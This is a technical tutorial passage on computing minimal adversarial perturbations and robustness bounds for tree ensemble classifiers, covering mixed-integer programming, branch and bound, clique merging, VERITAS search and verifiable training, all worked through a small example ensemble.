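In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) object to heuristic searches because the result depends on the starting point. They use mixed-integer programming to find a solution and prove that it is optimal. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) has the same aim but uses constraint programming. It represents numerical features by the intervals between thresholds and uses logical rules to keep the chosen paths through the trees consistent. Both methods can make the two leaf changes in the example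 together, even if the first alone is not an improvement.

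## Exact attacks by mixed-integer programming

The greedy search gets stuck because it evaluates each leaf change separately. An exact attack has to rule out every nearer adversarial tuple, including those that need several changes at once. Kantchelian and colleagues do this with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which minimises a linear function under linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can handle such programs, so the attacker only has to express the ensemble and the distance in this form.

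### Variables for tests and leaves

The program has no variable for the value of a feature. It has one binary variable for each threshold test, equal to 1 if the input passes the test. The example ensemble needs four:

- p1 for a ≤ 3 and p2 for a ≤ 6
- q1 for b ≤ 4 and q2 for b ≤ 5.

Trees that contain the same test share its variable. Each leaf i also has a continuous variable l_i between 0 and 1, which equals 1 if the input reaches that leaf. For the victim input (1, 3) and the L1 norm, the full program is:

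```
minimise    7 − 2p1 − 3p2 − q1 − q2

subject to  p1 ≤ p2,  q1 ≤ q2                       order of thresholds
            l1 + l2 = 1                             one leaf in tree 1
            l3 + l4 = 1                             one leaf in tree 2
            l5 + l6 + l7 = 1                        one leaf in tree 3
            l1 = p2                                 test in tree 1
            l3 = q2                                 test in tree 2
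            l5 = p1                                 root test in tree 3
            l6 ≤ q1 ≤ 1 − l7                        second test in tree 3
            −2l1 + 2l2 − l3 + 2l4 + l5 − 2l6 + 4l7 ≥ 0    class flip

            p1, p2, q1, q2 are 0 or 1;  each l is between 0 and 1
```

The ordering constraints encode the fact that a value of at most 3 is also at most 6. Without them, the solver could set p1 = 1 and p2 = 0, which no input can produce. Nine of the 16 ways to set the four binary variables satisfy these constraints, one for each cell into which the thresholds divide the plane.

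The next constraints link the leaf variables to the test variables. Every input reaches the root of a tree, so the leaf variables on the "yes" side of the root must sum to the root's test variable. An input might not reach a given lower node, so two inequalities replace the equality there. In tree 3, reaching leaf 6 forces q1 to be 1, and reaching leaf 7 forces it to be 0. If the input reaches leaf 5, both l6 and l7 are 0 and q1 can take either value.

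Once the test variables are whole numbers, they determine the values of the leaf variables. With p1 = 0 and q1 = 0, for example, l5 and l6 must be 0, so l7 must be 1. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore declare the leaf variables continuous, so the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

The last constraint requires the sum of the leaf values to have the opposite sign. Solvers can't enforce a strict inequality, so the program requires a score of at least 0 instead of more than 0. No valid tuple in the example scores exactly 0, so the two conditions are equivalent here. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* avoids ties in general by requiring a small positive margin.

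The size of the program grows in proportion to the size of the model. For an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4, the program needs at most 15,000 test variables and 16,000 leaf variables, even though there are 16^1000 ways to choose one leaf from each tree.

### Writing the distance as a linear function

The tests determine which interval contains each feature, and each interval is a fixed distance from the victim's value. Feature a starts at 1, so its distance is 0 if a ≤ 3, 2 if 3 < a ≤ 6, and 5 if a > 6. Passing the test a ≤ 6 (p2 = 1) reduces the distance from 5 to 2, and also passing a ≤ 3 (p1 = 1) reduces it to 0, so the distance is 5 − 3p2 − 2p1. The same calculation for b gives 2 − q1 − q2, and the program's objective is the sum of the two.

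A threshold below the victim's value gets a positive coefficient, because an input must move away from the victim to pass the test. If the victim had a = 8, the contribution of a would be 3p1 + 2p2.

Other norms change only this part of the program:

| Norm | Quantity to minimise | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 − p1 − q1 | 1 |
| L1 | 7 − 2p1 − 3p2 − q1 − q2 | 2 |
| L2, squared | 29 − 4p1 − 21p2 − q1 − 3q2 | 4 |
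| L∞ | z, where 5 − 2p1 − 3p2 ≤ z and 2 − q1 − q2 ≤ z | 2 |

The L2 objective stays linear because the attacker squares the distances before building the program. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* reports that the MILP of Parmentier and Vidal instead becomes a quadratic program under L2. L∞ needs one extra variable, z, that is at least as large as the change in every feature.

Adversarial examples can again approach the minimum of 2 but not reach it, because b has to exceed 5. Kantchelian and colleagues move such features 0.0001 past the edge. This distance is similar to the solver's numerical tolerance, so it is worth checking the resulting input on the original model.

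### Branch and bound

A solver could try every setting of the binary variables, but the number of settings doubles with each new test. Branch and bound avoids trying most of them by solving easier versions of the problem first.

The solver starts by letting the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1. This "linear relaxation" is much easier to solve. It allows every valid solution and some invalid ones, so its minimum can't be larger than the true minimum. In the example, the relaxation has a minimum of 4/3, with p1 = p2 = 1 and q1 = q2 = 1/3. In tree 2, leaf 3 gets a weight of 1/3 and leaf 4 gets 2/3, which brings the score to 0. No real input matches this solution, because an input reaches only one leaf in each tree, but the relaxation still proves that r* is at least 4/3.

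The solver then picks a fractional variable and splits the problem into two, one with the variable set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. One possible run is:

| Subproblem | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| whole problem | 1.33 | fractional, so split on q2 |
| b > 5 | 2 | whole-number solution: tuple (1, 4, 5) |
| b ≤ 5 | 1.71 | fractional, so split on p1 |
| b ≤ 5 and a ≤ 3 | none | no solution, since the score is −2 |
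| b ≤ 5 and a > 3 | 2.83 | discarded, since 2.83 is more than 2 |

The last subproblem contains (1, 3, 7), the tuple at distance 3 where the greedy search can get stuck. The solver doesn't have to find this tuple, because everything in that subproblem is at least 2.83 away and the solver already has an adversarial tuple at distance 2.

The subproblems together cover every input, and none can contain a nearer adversarial tuple, which proves that r* = 2. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi, which Kantchelian and colleagues used, combine branch and bound with many other techniques. Vidal and Ferry (2026) write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that better algorithms and hardware have made MILP solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

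### Stopping early and starting from a known example

If the attacker stops the solver early, the best adversarial tuple found so far gives an upper bound on r*, and the smallest lower bound among the unfinished subproblems gives a lower bound. After the first split in the example, the solver has a solution at distance 2 and one unfinished subproblem with a lower bound of 1.71. So r* is between 1.71 and 2, and the solution's distance is at most 17% larger than the minimum. The leaf-tuple attack can also be stopped early, but it gives only an upper bound.

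An attacker can also start the solver with a known adversarial example, such as one from the leaf-tuple attack, so that it can immediately discard every subproblem whose bound is no better. This warm start saves the time needed to find a good solution, but it doesn't raise the lower bound. In the example, a solver that starts with (1, 4, 5) still has to deal with the subproblem b ≤ 5. Kantchelian and colleagues used a warm start for a hardened model that the solver could not finish.

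An attacker who only needs to know whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance can make that distance a constraint and accept any solution. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes this version as potentially much easier than finding the minimum. Under L∞, the limit also fixes the results of many split tests before the solver runs. In the example, any limit below 2 forces p1, p2 and q2 to be 1, which leaves the program without a solution. Because the lack of a solution proves robustness within that distance, *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) presents the method as a way to both find adversarial examples and certify that none exist.

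### Why the choice of constraints affects the speed

Two programs with the same whole-number solutions can have different relaxations. All leaf values in the example are whole numbers, so a positive score is at least 1. Replacing "≥ 0" with "≥ 1" in the class-flip constraint therefore excludes no adversarial example, but it raises the minimum of the relaxation from 1.33 to 2. A solver that starts with (1, 4, 5) would then prove that combination optimal without branching.

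For the same reason, Kantchelian and colleagues avoid "big-M" constraints. A more direct program might have a variable for a itself and connect it to p1 with

a ≤ 3 + M(1 − p1)

where M is a large constant that switches the limit off when p1 = 0. In the relaxation this constraint is nearly useless. If M = 1,000, setting p1 to 0.997 already lets a rise to 6.

Operations researchers have studied similar programs for optimising over trained ensembles, for example to find the decision with the best predicted outcome. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses one binary variable per leaf, with exactly one active leaf in each tree, to put random forests and boosted trees inside larger optimisation models.

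*Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017) compares two ways of connecting leaves to tests. The weaker one treats each leaf as the product of the tests on its path and replaces the products with linear constraints. Suppose a root test has two leaves on each side and its variable is 1/2. Constraints on individual leaves allow both "yes" leaves a weight of 1/2, for a total of 1, while a constraint on the whole "yes" side, like those in the program of Kantchelian and colleagues, limits the total to 1/2. The paper proves that its own formulation is at least as tight as the product version and finds it much easier to solve.

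Biggs and Perakis (2023), in *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations*, show that the relaxations of earlier formulations can have fractional corner points even for a single tree. They propose a formulation whose relaxation has none for a single tree. Combining several trees generally reintroduces fractional corner points, but the new formulation still tends to solve faster than the earlier ones, especially with few trees.

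### Adding rules about valid inputs

A MILP can include facts about the data that a distance doesn't capture. Suppose a payment record stores its method as three features, "card", "transfer" and "cash", of which exactly one is 1 and the others are 0. This is called one-hot encoding. An attack that treats the features as independent could return a payment with two methods or none. Kantchelian and colleagues prevent this with a single constraint. If p_i is 1 when feature i is 0, then for K such features

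p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K = K − 1

Switching from card to cash changes two features, so a weight of 1/2 on each in the L0 objective makes the switch count as one change.

The difficulty of changing a feature can also depend on the direction of the change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, point out that removing a signature from malware is easier than adding one signed by Microsoft, and that buying new domain names is cheaper for spammers than renting new servers. Such differences only change the coefficients of the objective, because the attacker can assign any penalty to each interval of a feature.

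If a unit change in b is weighted three times as heavily as a unit change in a, the objective becomes 11 − 2p1 − 3p2 − 3q1 − 3q2. The objective is now 6 for the tuple (1, 4, 5) and 5 for (1, 3, 7), so (1, 3, 7), where the greedy search got stuck under L1, becomes the best tuple.

Rules that link features are often just as short. Suppose that b can exceed 5 only if a exceeds 3. The constraint p1 ≤ q2 expresses this, since a ≤ 3 then forces b ≤ 5. It excludes (1, 4, 5), which raises the minimum L1 distance from 2 to 3. The program records only intervals, so for a rule about exact values, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts, the attacker would have to add variables for the values themselves.

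*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* also requires the result to resemble real data. It adds an isolation forest, a set of random trees that isolate unusual inputs after only a few tests. The program encodes this forest in the same way as the classifier's trees and limits the result's anomaly score. Without this limit, the nearest input of the other class was plausible by this measure in 96% of cases on the Adult income data, but in only 18% on a dataset of wheat seeds. With the limit, all results were plausible, and the median time of the MILP increased by a factor of 1.7 to 5.3, depending on the dataset.

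### How easily tree ensembles could be evaded in 2016

Kantchelian and colleagues used their program to compare tree ensembles with other classifiers on the task of distinguishing 2s from 6s in MNIST images. They selected 100 test images that every model classified correctly, then measured how much each image had to change before each model misclassified it.

| Model | Test error | Distances found |
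|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with L1 or L2 regularisation | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees: 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest: 80 trees of depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| Convex polytope machine, built from 60 linear classifiers | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | upper bounds |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | upper bounds |

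Boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest models to evade under all four norms. The linear models made at least six times as many errors on normal images, yet evading them took larger changes, so high accuracy on those images did not imply robustness.

The support vector machine appeared to be the hardest to evade, but this result is less certain. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked it and the neural network with gradient descent, or with a feature-by-feature search for L0. These attacks give only upper bounds on the smallest evasion distance, so both models may have been easier to evade than they seemed. The distances for the trees and the linear models are exact, so the comparison between them doesn't have this problem.

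The experiment covers one simple image task and models tuned for accuracy, with settings chosen on the test images. It doesn't establish that tree ensembles are always the more fragile choice, particularly on tabular data, where people mostly use them.

### Searching for pairs and triples of inputs

An attack starts from a known victim input, but recent work uses copies of the same variables to analyze the whole model without one.

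*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal et al., 2025) looks for two inputs that differ only in chosen features but fall in different classes. If the chosen feature is a protected attribute, the pair is evidence of unfairness. The program has two copies of every variable, one for each input, and requires every test on the other features to have the same result in both copies. When feature b is chosen in the example, p1 and p2 must each keep the same value across the copies, while q1 and q2 may change. The inputs (1, 3) and (1, 6) are a solution, with scores of −2 and +1.

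Ahmad and colleagues also require both predictions to be confident. With their setting, one score must be at least 0.62 and the other at most −0.62, which correspond to probabilities of 65% and 35%. They use a pseudo-Boolean solver, which handles arithmetic constraints on variables that are all 0 or 1, and they round the leaf values to a fixed precision. The rounding never makes the solver miss a real pair, so a "no pair" result is reliable. At the precision they used, a reported pair may miss the required scores by about 0.1, but the two inputs still fall in different classes.

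In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) sped up the 2016 MILP by adding logically redundant constraints. In the example, leaves 1, 2 and 5 depend only on a, so when only b may change, both inputs must agree on whether they reach each of these leaves. The whole difference in score must then come from leaves 3, 4, 6 and 7. Every real pair of inputs already satisfies these conditions, but stating them explicitly helps the solver. Varshney and colleagues also set the solver to maximise the difference between the two scores, which guides the search towards a solution.

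The tests covered 1,290 questions on models with up to 800 trees, with a limit of one hour per question. The original encoding ran out of time on 153 questions and the pseudo-Boolean method on 205, while the new encoding finished them all. On average, the new encoding was about eight times as fast as the original and five times as fast as the pseudo-Boolean method. On models with more than two classes, it was about fifteen times as fast as the original. These gains don't carry over directly to the search for r*, because the redundant constraints compare two unknown inputs and an ordinary attack has only one.

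A solver can choose inputs that would never occur in practice. In one MNIST example from Varshney and colleagues, two inputs classified as 3 and 8 were both meaningless blobs. Varshney and colleagues therefore added constraints that exclude regions without training data, and replaced the objective with an estimate of how likely the inputs are. The estimate is a product of probabilities, one for each feature, and taking logarithms turns it into a linear sum. Together, the two changes reduced the inputs' average distance to the data from 0.57 to 0.17.

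*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses three copies of the variables to search for glitches, where the output flips and then flips back as one feature rises slightly. For example, an admissions model might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. In a breast-cancer model, Chandra and colleagues found a narrow range where the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased. Three oncologists confirmed this was an anomaly.

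Running time depended heavily on the solver. Gurobi took 0.8 seconds on average to decide whether a given feature of one diabetes model had a glitch. Z3, which solves logical formulas that include arithmetic, took 1,149 seconds. On two ijcnn models, Gurobi solved all 44 such problems, while Z3 solved none within 5,000 seconds each. Finding the largest glitch in a model was harder. Gurobi did not finish on five of 15 models, but it still returned the largest glitch it had found.

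### Other exact solvers

MILP is no longer the fastest exact method for every ensemble. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* compared MILP with a new constraint-programming method and with MaxSAT, which minimizes the total weight of unsatisfied logical clauses. The standard test used ten datasets and ensembles of 100 trees of depth 5.

Constraint programming and MILP both found and proved the optimum for more than 99% of the inputs within 15 minutes. On forests that average their trees' probabilities, the median time per input ranged across datasets from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds for constraint programming and from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for MILP. Much of the difference came from building the program, and the solving times alone were very similar. An attacker with many victims can build the constraints once and change only the objective and the target class, so MILP remains competitive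 for such an attacker.

MaxSAT was fastest when each tree cast one vote, because the class-flip constraint then involves only counting votes. It did much worse with numerical leaf values, which require far larger logical formulas, so it is poorly suited to boosted trees.

These solvers each return a single best input. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the regions of the input space where a small change to chosen features can alter the class. The method represents the ensemble as an algebraic decision diagram, a graph that merges repeated parts of the trees, and splits the count into smaller problems. The count shows whether a model has one isolated weak spot or many, which the distance to the nearest adversarial example cannot show.

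## Searching leaf combinations with guaranteed bounds

A general-purpose solver uses only the information about boxes and leaf tuples that is encoded in its constraints. Several methods instead search the leaf combinations directly, as the leaf-tuple attack does, but also prove that some combinations cannot exist. They can therefore give a lower bound on r* without finding its exact value.

### From a bound on the score to a bound on the distance

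These methods fix a radius ε around the victim input and look at the highest score that any input within it can get. Computing this maximum exactly is hard, but an upper bound U on it is often enough:

- If U is zero or negative, no adversarial example exists within ε, so r* is at least ε.
- If the search finds an input within ε that has a positive score, r* is at most ε.
- If U is positive but the search has found no such input, nothing follows.

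An upper bound on the score thus gives a lower bound on the distance. Chen and colleagues use a ten-step binary search to find the largest radius they can prove safe, trying a larger radius when a proof succeeds and a smaller one when it fails. Overestimating the score can make the final lower bound smaller than necessary, but the bound remains valid.

### Clique merging

Under L∞, Chen and colleagues compute U by discarding the leaves outside the radius and adding up each tree's highest remaining leaf value. In the example ensemble, with a radius of 1.5 around (1, 3), a ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 and b from 1.5 to 4.5. Only leaves 1, 3 and 5 remain, so the score cannot exceed −2 − 1 + 1 = −2.

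A binary search that starts with the interval from 0 to 6 begins as follows.

| Radius | Surviving leaves | Bound on the score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | all except 2 | −2 + 2 + 4 = +4 | try a smaller radius |
| 1.5 | 1, 3, 5 | −2 | try a larger radius |
| 2.25 | all except 2 | +4 | try a smaller radius |
| 1.875 | 1, 3, 5 | −2 | try a larger radius |

The search has now proved that r* is at least 1.875, and further steps approach the true value of 2.

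Adding up the best values ignores whether the leaves are compatible. Chen and colleagues' method works for any box of permitted inputs, so it can handle an attacker who can change a by any amount but must leave b at 3. They used it on MNIST to find pixels that cannot change the predicted digit on their own.

With b fixed at 3, leaves 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 survive. The best values add up to 2 − 1 + 1 = +2, but they come from leaves 2, 3 and 5, and no input can reach both leaf 2 and leaf 5. Merging trees removes this error, because it keeps only compatible combinations of leaves. Merging trees 1 and 3 gives three combinations:

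- leaves 1 and 5, with a sum of −1
- leaves 1 and 6, with a sum of −4
- leaves 2 and 6, with a sum of 0.

The highest sum is 0, and leaf 3 adds −1, so the score is at most −1 and changing *a* alone cannot flip the class. If the method had merged trees 1 and 2 first, the bound would have stayed at +2, because their surviving leaves are all compatible.

A cheaper improvement checks only neighbouring trees in a fixed order. For each leaf, it stores the highest total of any path that ends there:

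d_i = v_i + max d_j

Here v_i is the value of leaf i, and the maximum is over leaves j of the previous tree that overlap leaf i. This also gives +2 with the trees in the order 1, 2, 3, because trees 1 and 3 are not neighbours, but it gives −1 in the order 2, 1, 3.

On large models, Chen and colleagues merge small groups of trees, then merge those groups, and stop after a few levels. With 400 trees, merging in pairs twice leaves 100 groups of four. Merging everything into one group would give the exact maximum, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

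### How close the lower bounds come to r*

Chen and colleagues compared merging with the linear relaxation of the MILP, which also gives a lower bound. On the HIGGS model, merging gave an average bound of 0.0022 in 1.3 seconds per input, while the relaxation gave 0.00035 in 50 minutes. The exact average was 0.0028. Across nine standard boosted models, the average bound from merging was 66% to 100% of the exact average. For the larger models, the exact average covers only 50 of the 500 inputs.

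Zhang and colleagues put such lower bounds next to the results of the leaf-tuple attack. For the standard boosted trees on MNIST, the average distances were:

| Norm | Lower bound | Exact r* | Leaf-tuple attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| L2 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.072 |
| L1 | 0.013 | 0.207 | 0.341 |

Without the exact solver, we would know only that the average r* under L∞ lies between 0.011 and 0.029. The exact average is closer to the lower bound, so most of this gap comes from the attack overestimating r*. But the exact average again covers only 50 inputs, and it depends on which inputs are chosen. Chen and colleagues reported an exact average of 0.011 on the same model, also from 50 inputs.

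The lower bounds are much weaker under L1 and L2. An L∞ lower bound also holds for these two norms, because the largest change to any feature never exceeds the Euclidean length of the changes or the sum of their absolute values. The methods designed for L1 and L2 barely improved on the L∞ bound here.

### VERITAS: building a tuple one tree at a time

Merging gives little control over the running time. Devos, Meert and Davis (2021), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, timed it on ten inputs from the covtype data. Two levels of pairwise merging took 0.43 seconds on average, and three levels took 11 seconds. With four levels, the program used up its 8 GiB of memory after eight and a half minutes.

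Their own method, VERITAS, builds leaf tuples one tree at a time and extends the most promising one first. It is a version of A*, a standard search algorithm that ranks partial solutions by their value so far plus an optimistic estimate of what remains. For a partial tuple s, the estimate is

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. To compute h(s), the search takes each remaining tree, finds the highest-valued leaf that overlaps the box of s, and adds up these values.

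For A* to find the true maximum, f(s) must never be lower than the score of any valid tuple that extends s. A heuristic h with this property is called admissible. The proof is short:

1. Let D be a valid tuple that extends s. Some input reaches all of D's leaves, so each of them overlaps the box of s.
2. In each remaining tree, D's leaf is therefore one of the leaves that h(s) considers, and its value is at most the highest value among them.
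3. Adding up over the remaining trees shows that h(s) is at least as large as the total D still has to gain. So f(s) is at least the score of D.

Adding a leaf to a partial tuple shrinks its box and reduces the number of compatible leaves in the other trees, so f never rises. Every valid tuple that the search has not yet completed extends some partial tuple on its list, so the highest f on the list is always an upper bound on the score. When a complete tuple has the highest f on the list, that f is its actual score, and no other tuple can score higher.

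With an L∞ radius of 2.5 in the example, tree 1 can only contribute leaf 1. The search then creates these tuples:

| Tuple so far | Sum of its values, g | Best remaining values, h | Estimate, f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | −2 | 2 + 4 | +4 |
| (1, 3) | −3 | 4 | +1 |
| (1, 4) | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| (1, 4, 5) | +1 | none | +1 |
| (1, 4, 7) | +4 | none | +4 |

The search returns (1, 4, 7) without ever extending (1, 3).

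If b must stay at 3, one step is enough for a proof. Choosing leaf 1 gives an estimate of −2 − 1 + 1 = −2. Choosing leaf 2 rules out leaf 5, so the estimate is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. Both estimates are negative, so the search can stop. This step accounts for the conflict between leaves 2 and 5 without listing all leaf combinations for any group of trees.

Like merging, VERITAS still takes exponential time in the worst case. Each estimate also takes time to compute, because the search must compare the current box with the leaves of all remaining trees.

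### Finding adversarial examples early

Plain A* can take a long time to complete its first tuple. Short partial tuples have many undecided trees, and h assumes the best about each of them, so the search keeps returning to them. The relaxed version gives these assumptions less weight:

f(s) = g(s) + w · h(s), with w between 0 and 1

Nearly complete tuples now move up the list. The first complete tuple may not have the highest score, but it is an adversarial example if its score is positive. The search can then raise w step by step and reuse its list. Devos and colleagues use this version mainly to get concrete examples quickly, because the upper bounds from plain A* tend to converge faster.

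They state that the best possible score is at most the score found divided by w. This bound requires non-negative leaf values. If the relaxed search found a score of −2 with w = 0.5, the formula would put the maximum at −4, below a score already found. Adding a constant to every leaf value in a tree can remove the negative values, and it changes every total score by the same amount. In the example, adding 2, 1 and 2 to the three trees makes all values at least zero and raises every score by 5. If the search finds (1, 4, 5) with w = 0.5, the raised score is 6. The best raised score is at most 12, so the best original score is at most 7.

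### How well VERITAS works

In a preprint, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) tested VERITAS on a boosted MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5. They ran 1,260 tests, each measuring how far an image was from being classified as a particular wrong digit. In 99% of the tests, VERITAS proved its distance optimal by finding an adversarial example within one radius and ruling one out within a smaller radius. Pixel values are whole numbers, so if an example exists within 12.4 but not within 11.7, the minimum must be 12. Merging gave the same lower bound in 84.5% of the tests and a worse one in the rest.

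The published version replaced this test with one on larger models, where the time limits often left a gap. The next table shows the average lower bound as a percentage of the exact average, and the average time per input.

| Dataset | Merging | VERITAS | MILP time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype | 56.9% in 2.9 s | 99.2% in 0.5 s | 37 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8% in 0.25 s | 90.8% in 6.5 s | 85 s |
| HIGGS | 46.3% in 2.9 s | 88.1% in 1.5 s | 2,640 s |
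| ijcnn | 90.0% in 2.8 s | 99.5% in 0.3 s | 9.3 s |
| MNIST | 83.5% in 4.3 s | 85.5% in 2.2 s | 30 s |
| Web spam | 68.5% in 1.2 s | 94.7% in 1.3 s | 36 s |
| MNIST 2 or 6 | 91.7% in 0.07 s | 95.1% in 1.6 s | 0.7 s |

VERITAS gave the better bound on every dataset, though the difference was small on MNIST. For the model that distinguishes 2s from 6s, the exact solver took less time than VERITAS, so there was no reason to approximate. Devos and colleagues could not explain why this 1,000-tree model was so easy to solve exactly.

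A MILP solver that stops early also returns two bounds, but in these tests they stayed loose until shortly before the solver finished. The MILP runs took 114 hours in total, and stopping each one once its lower bound reached 80% of its upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes. VERITAS took 2.7 hours in total, and 82% of its answers were within 20% of the optimum.

### The most extreme score or the nearest flip

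VERITAS searches for the highest-scoring input within a fixed radius, while the leaf-tuple attack searches for the nearest input with a positive score, however small. In the example, with an L∞ radius of 6, VERITAS returns (2, 4, 7), with a score of +8 at distance 5, although the nearest adversarial tuples are at distance 2. Finding r* with VERITAS requires repeating the search with different radii.

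Cascioli and colleagues found that MNIST digits altered by the exact MILP attack looked more like the originals than those altered by VERITAS, which had pushed the model towards a confident mistake.

Maximising the score is also useful when there is no victim input. Devos and colleagues did this with a model of football shots to find where a player outside the penalty area should shoot from. One group of the resulting locations was near the corner flags, where scoring is very difficult, but 8 of the 11 shots from there in the training data had been goals. The people who recorded the matches had probably labelled most kicks from the corner as passes, counting them as shots only when they led to a goal or a save.

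### Forcing one particular class

When there are several classes, an attacker who only wants the model to be wrong can compare the victim's class with one rival at a time. An attacker who wants a particular class must find an input where that class scores higher than all the others.

Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, show that comparing a class with each rival separately is not enough to establish that some input makes the ensemble predict that class. In their example, a random forest gives classes 0, 1 and 2 the totals 15, 6 and 18 on one input, and 16, 20 and 8 on another. Class 0 beats class 1 on the first input and class 2 on the second, but the forest predicts class 0 for neither. No input can make it predict class 0, because beating class 1 requires a height below 200 and beating class 2 requires a height of at least 200.

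An extension of VERITAS considers all classes in one search. For each rival class, it adds up the target's highest remaining leaf values and subtracts the rival's lowest remaining ones. The smallest of these differences is an upper bound on the target's lead over its strongest rival. If the bound is negative, the attacker cannot force the target class.

On six real datasets, separate comparisons were inconclusive in 7% to 30% of the tests. The paper's introduction calls these results incorrect robustness checks, which is too broad because all the tests were about forcing the model to predict a particular class. The combined search was slower on boosted models, where it has to handle the trees of every class instead of just two classes. On MNIST it took 0.84 seconds on average, while the separate comparisons took less than 0.01 seconds. On random forests it was sometimes faster, because the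 same trees serve all classes.

### Reusing what earlier attacks changed

An evaluation usually attacks thousands of inputs to the same model. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that successful attacks tend to change the same few features. In 10,000 adversarial examples each for MNIST and web spam, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

Their method counts how often each feature changes in a first batch of attacks, then lets later attacks change only the features that changed most often. All other features keep the victim's values, which makes many branches unreachable, so the method can delete them. If it selects only b in the example, a stays fixed at 1, which reduces tree 1 to leaf 1 and tree 3 to leaf 5. Searching tree 2 alone then finds the nearest adversarial tuple, (1, 4, 5).

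Any adversarial example for the pruned trees also fools the full model, because it cannot reach a deleted branch. But if the search fails, the full model may still have an adversarial example. If the method had selected a instead of b, it would have found nothing, even though an adversarial example exists. Cascioli and colleagues call this a false negative.

To limit false negatives, the method starts with 5% of the features and tests the selection on 100 victims. If the pruned search misses more than 15 adversarial examples that the full search finds, the method selects more features, up to 40%. This rule is meant to keep the true false negative rate below 25% with 90% confidence. The measured rate averaged 6.4% and was at most 11.8%, with about 19% of the features selected.

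Cascioli and colleagues combined pruning with both VERITAS and the MILP attack on ten datasets. The pruned searches were 1.6 to 35.9 times faster than the full ones. The largest speedup was for VERITAS on a random forest trained on road-safety data, where pruning cut the time for 10,000 victims from 52 minutes to about a minute and a half.

A "mixed" version restores completeness by running the full search whenever the pruned one fails or takes too long, so it finds an adversarial example within the radius if the full search can. The fallback reduces the speedup to between 1.0 and 7.2 times, with 4.5 times on the road-safety forest. The mixed version needed the full search for about 8% of victims on boosted trees and 22% on random forests.

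The fallback is guaranteed to determine whether an adversarial example exists within the radius, but not to find the nearest one. The mixed version accepts any adversarial example it finds on the pruned trees, even if changing another feature would give a smaller perturbation. The distances it finds with the exact MILP attack are therefore only upper bounds on r*.

### Logic solvers and other verifiers

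Another exact approach uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. Each tree becomes a nested condition. Tree 3 of the example is

if a ≤ 3 then 1, else if b ≤ 4 then −2, else 4

To check a radius of 1.5, the user asks the solver for values of a and b within 1.5 of the victim's that make the sum of the three trees positive. The solver either returns such values or proves that none exist. For formulas like this one, the solver always finishes eventually, but Devos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SMT tends to be much slower than MILP.

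SMT solvers are still useful for rules that are easy to write in logic. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses one to check whether models of earthquake-related ground movement obey physical rules for every possible input. If a model breaks a rule, the solver returns an input for which the rule fails.

Two other tools work with boxes:

- VoTE, from *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), lists the valid leaf tuples and checks a property on each. This becomes impractical when there are too many tuples.
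- Silva, by Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, follows whole boxes of inputs through the trees at once. It can give complete answers and return concrete adversarial examples.

VoTE took much less time on boosted trees than on random forests with the same settings. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* also found boosted trees easier to verify, although the models differed in size. But in Zhang and colleagues' MILP runs on MNIST, the solver took 21 seconds per input on a random forest and 375 seconds on boosted trees, each with 400 trees of depth 8. The type of ensemble alone therefore doesn't predict how long a proof will take.

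### Training ensembles that are easy to verify

Verification is hard because one change to a feature can affect several trees at once. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) avoids this with "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds on the same feature are more than 2k apart, where k is the most a feature can move in either direction. A change to a feature can then cross thresholds in only one tree. The example ensemble meets this condition only for k below 0.5, because trees 2 and 3 test b at 5 and 4.

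The verifier can then attack each tree separately and combine the results. If each tree has one vote, it sorts the trees by how much the input must change to flip each vote, then flips the votes that need the smallest changes first. With N nodes and m trees, this takes O(N + m log m) time.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, extends the idea to boosted trees, whose leaf values differ in size. Under L∞, the verifier can still handle each tree separately, because changing one feature doesn't limit how far the attacker can change the others. Under L1 and L2, changes to all features share one perturbation budget. Choosing which trees to flip within that budget is the knapsack problem that makes boosted stumps hard to verify, and spreading out the thresholds does not remove it.

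## Black-box attacks on step functions

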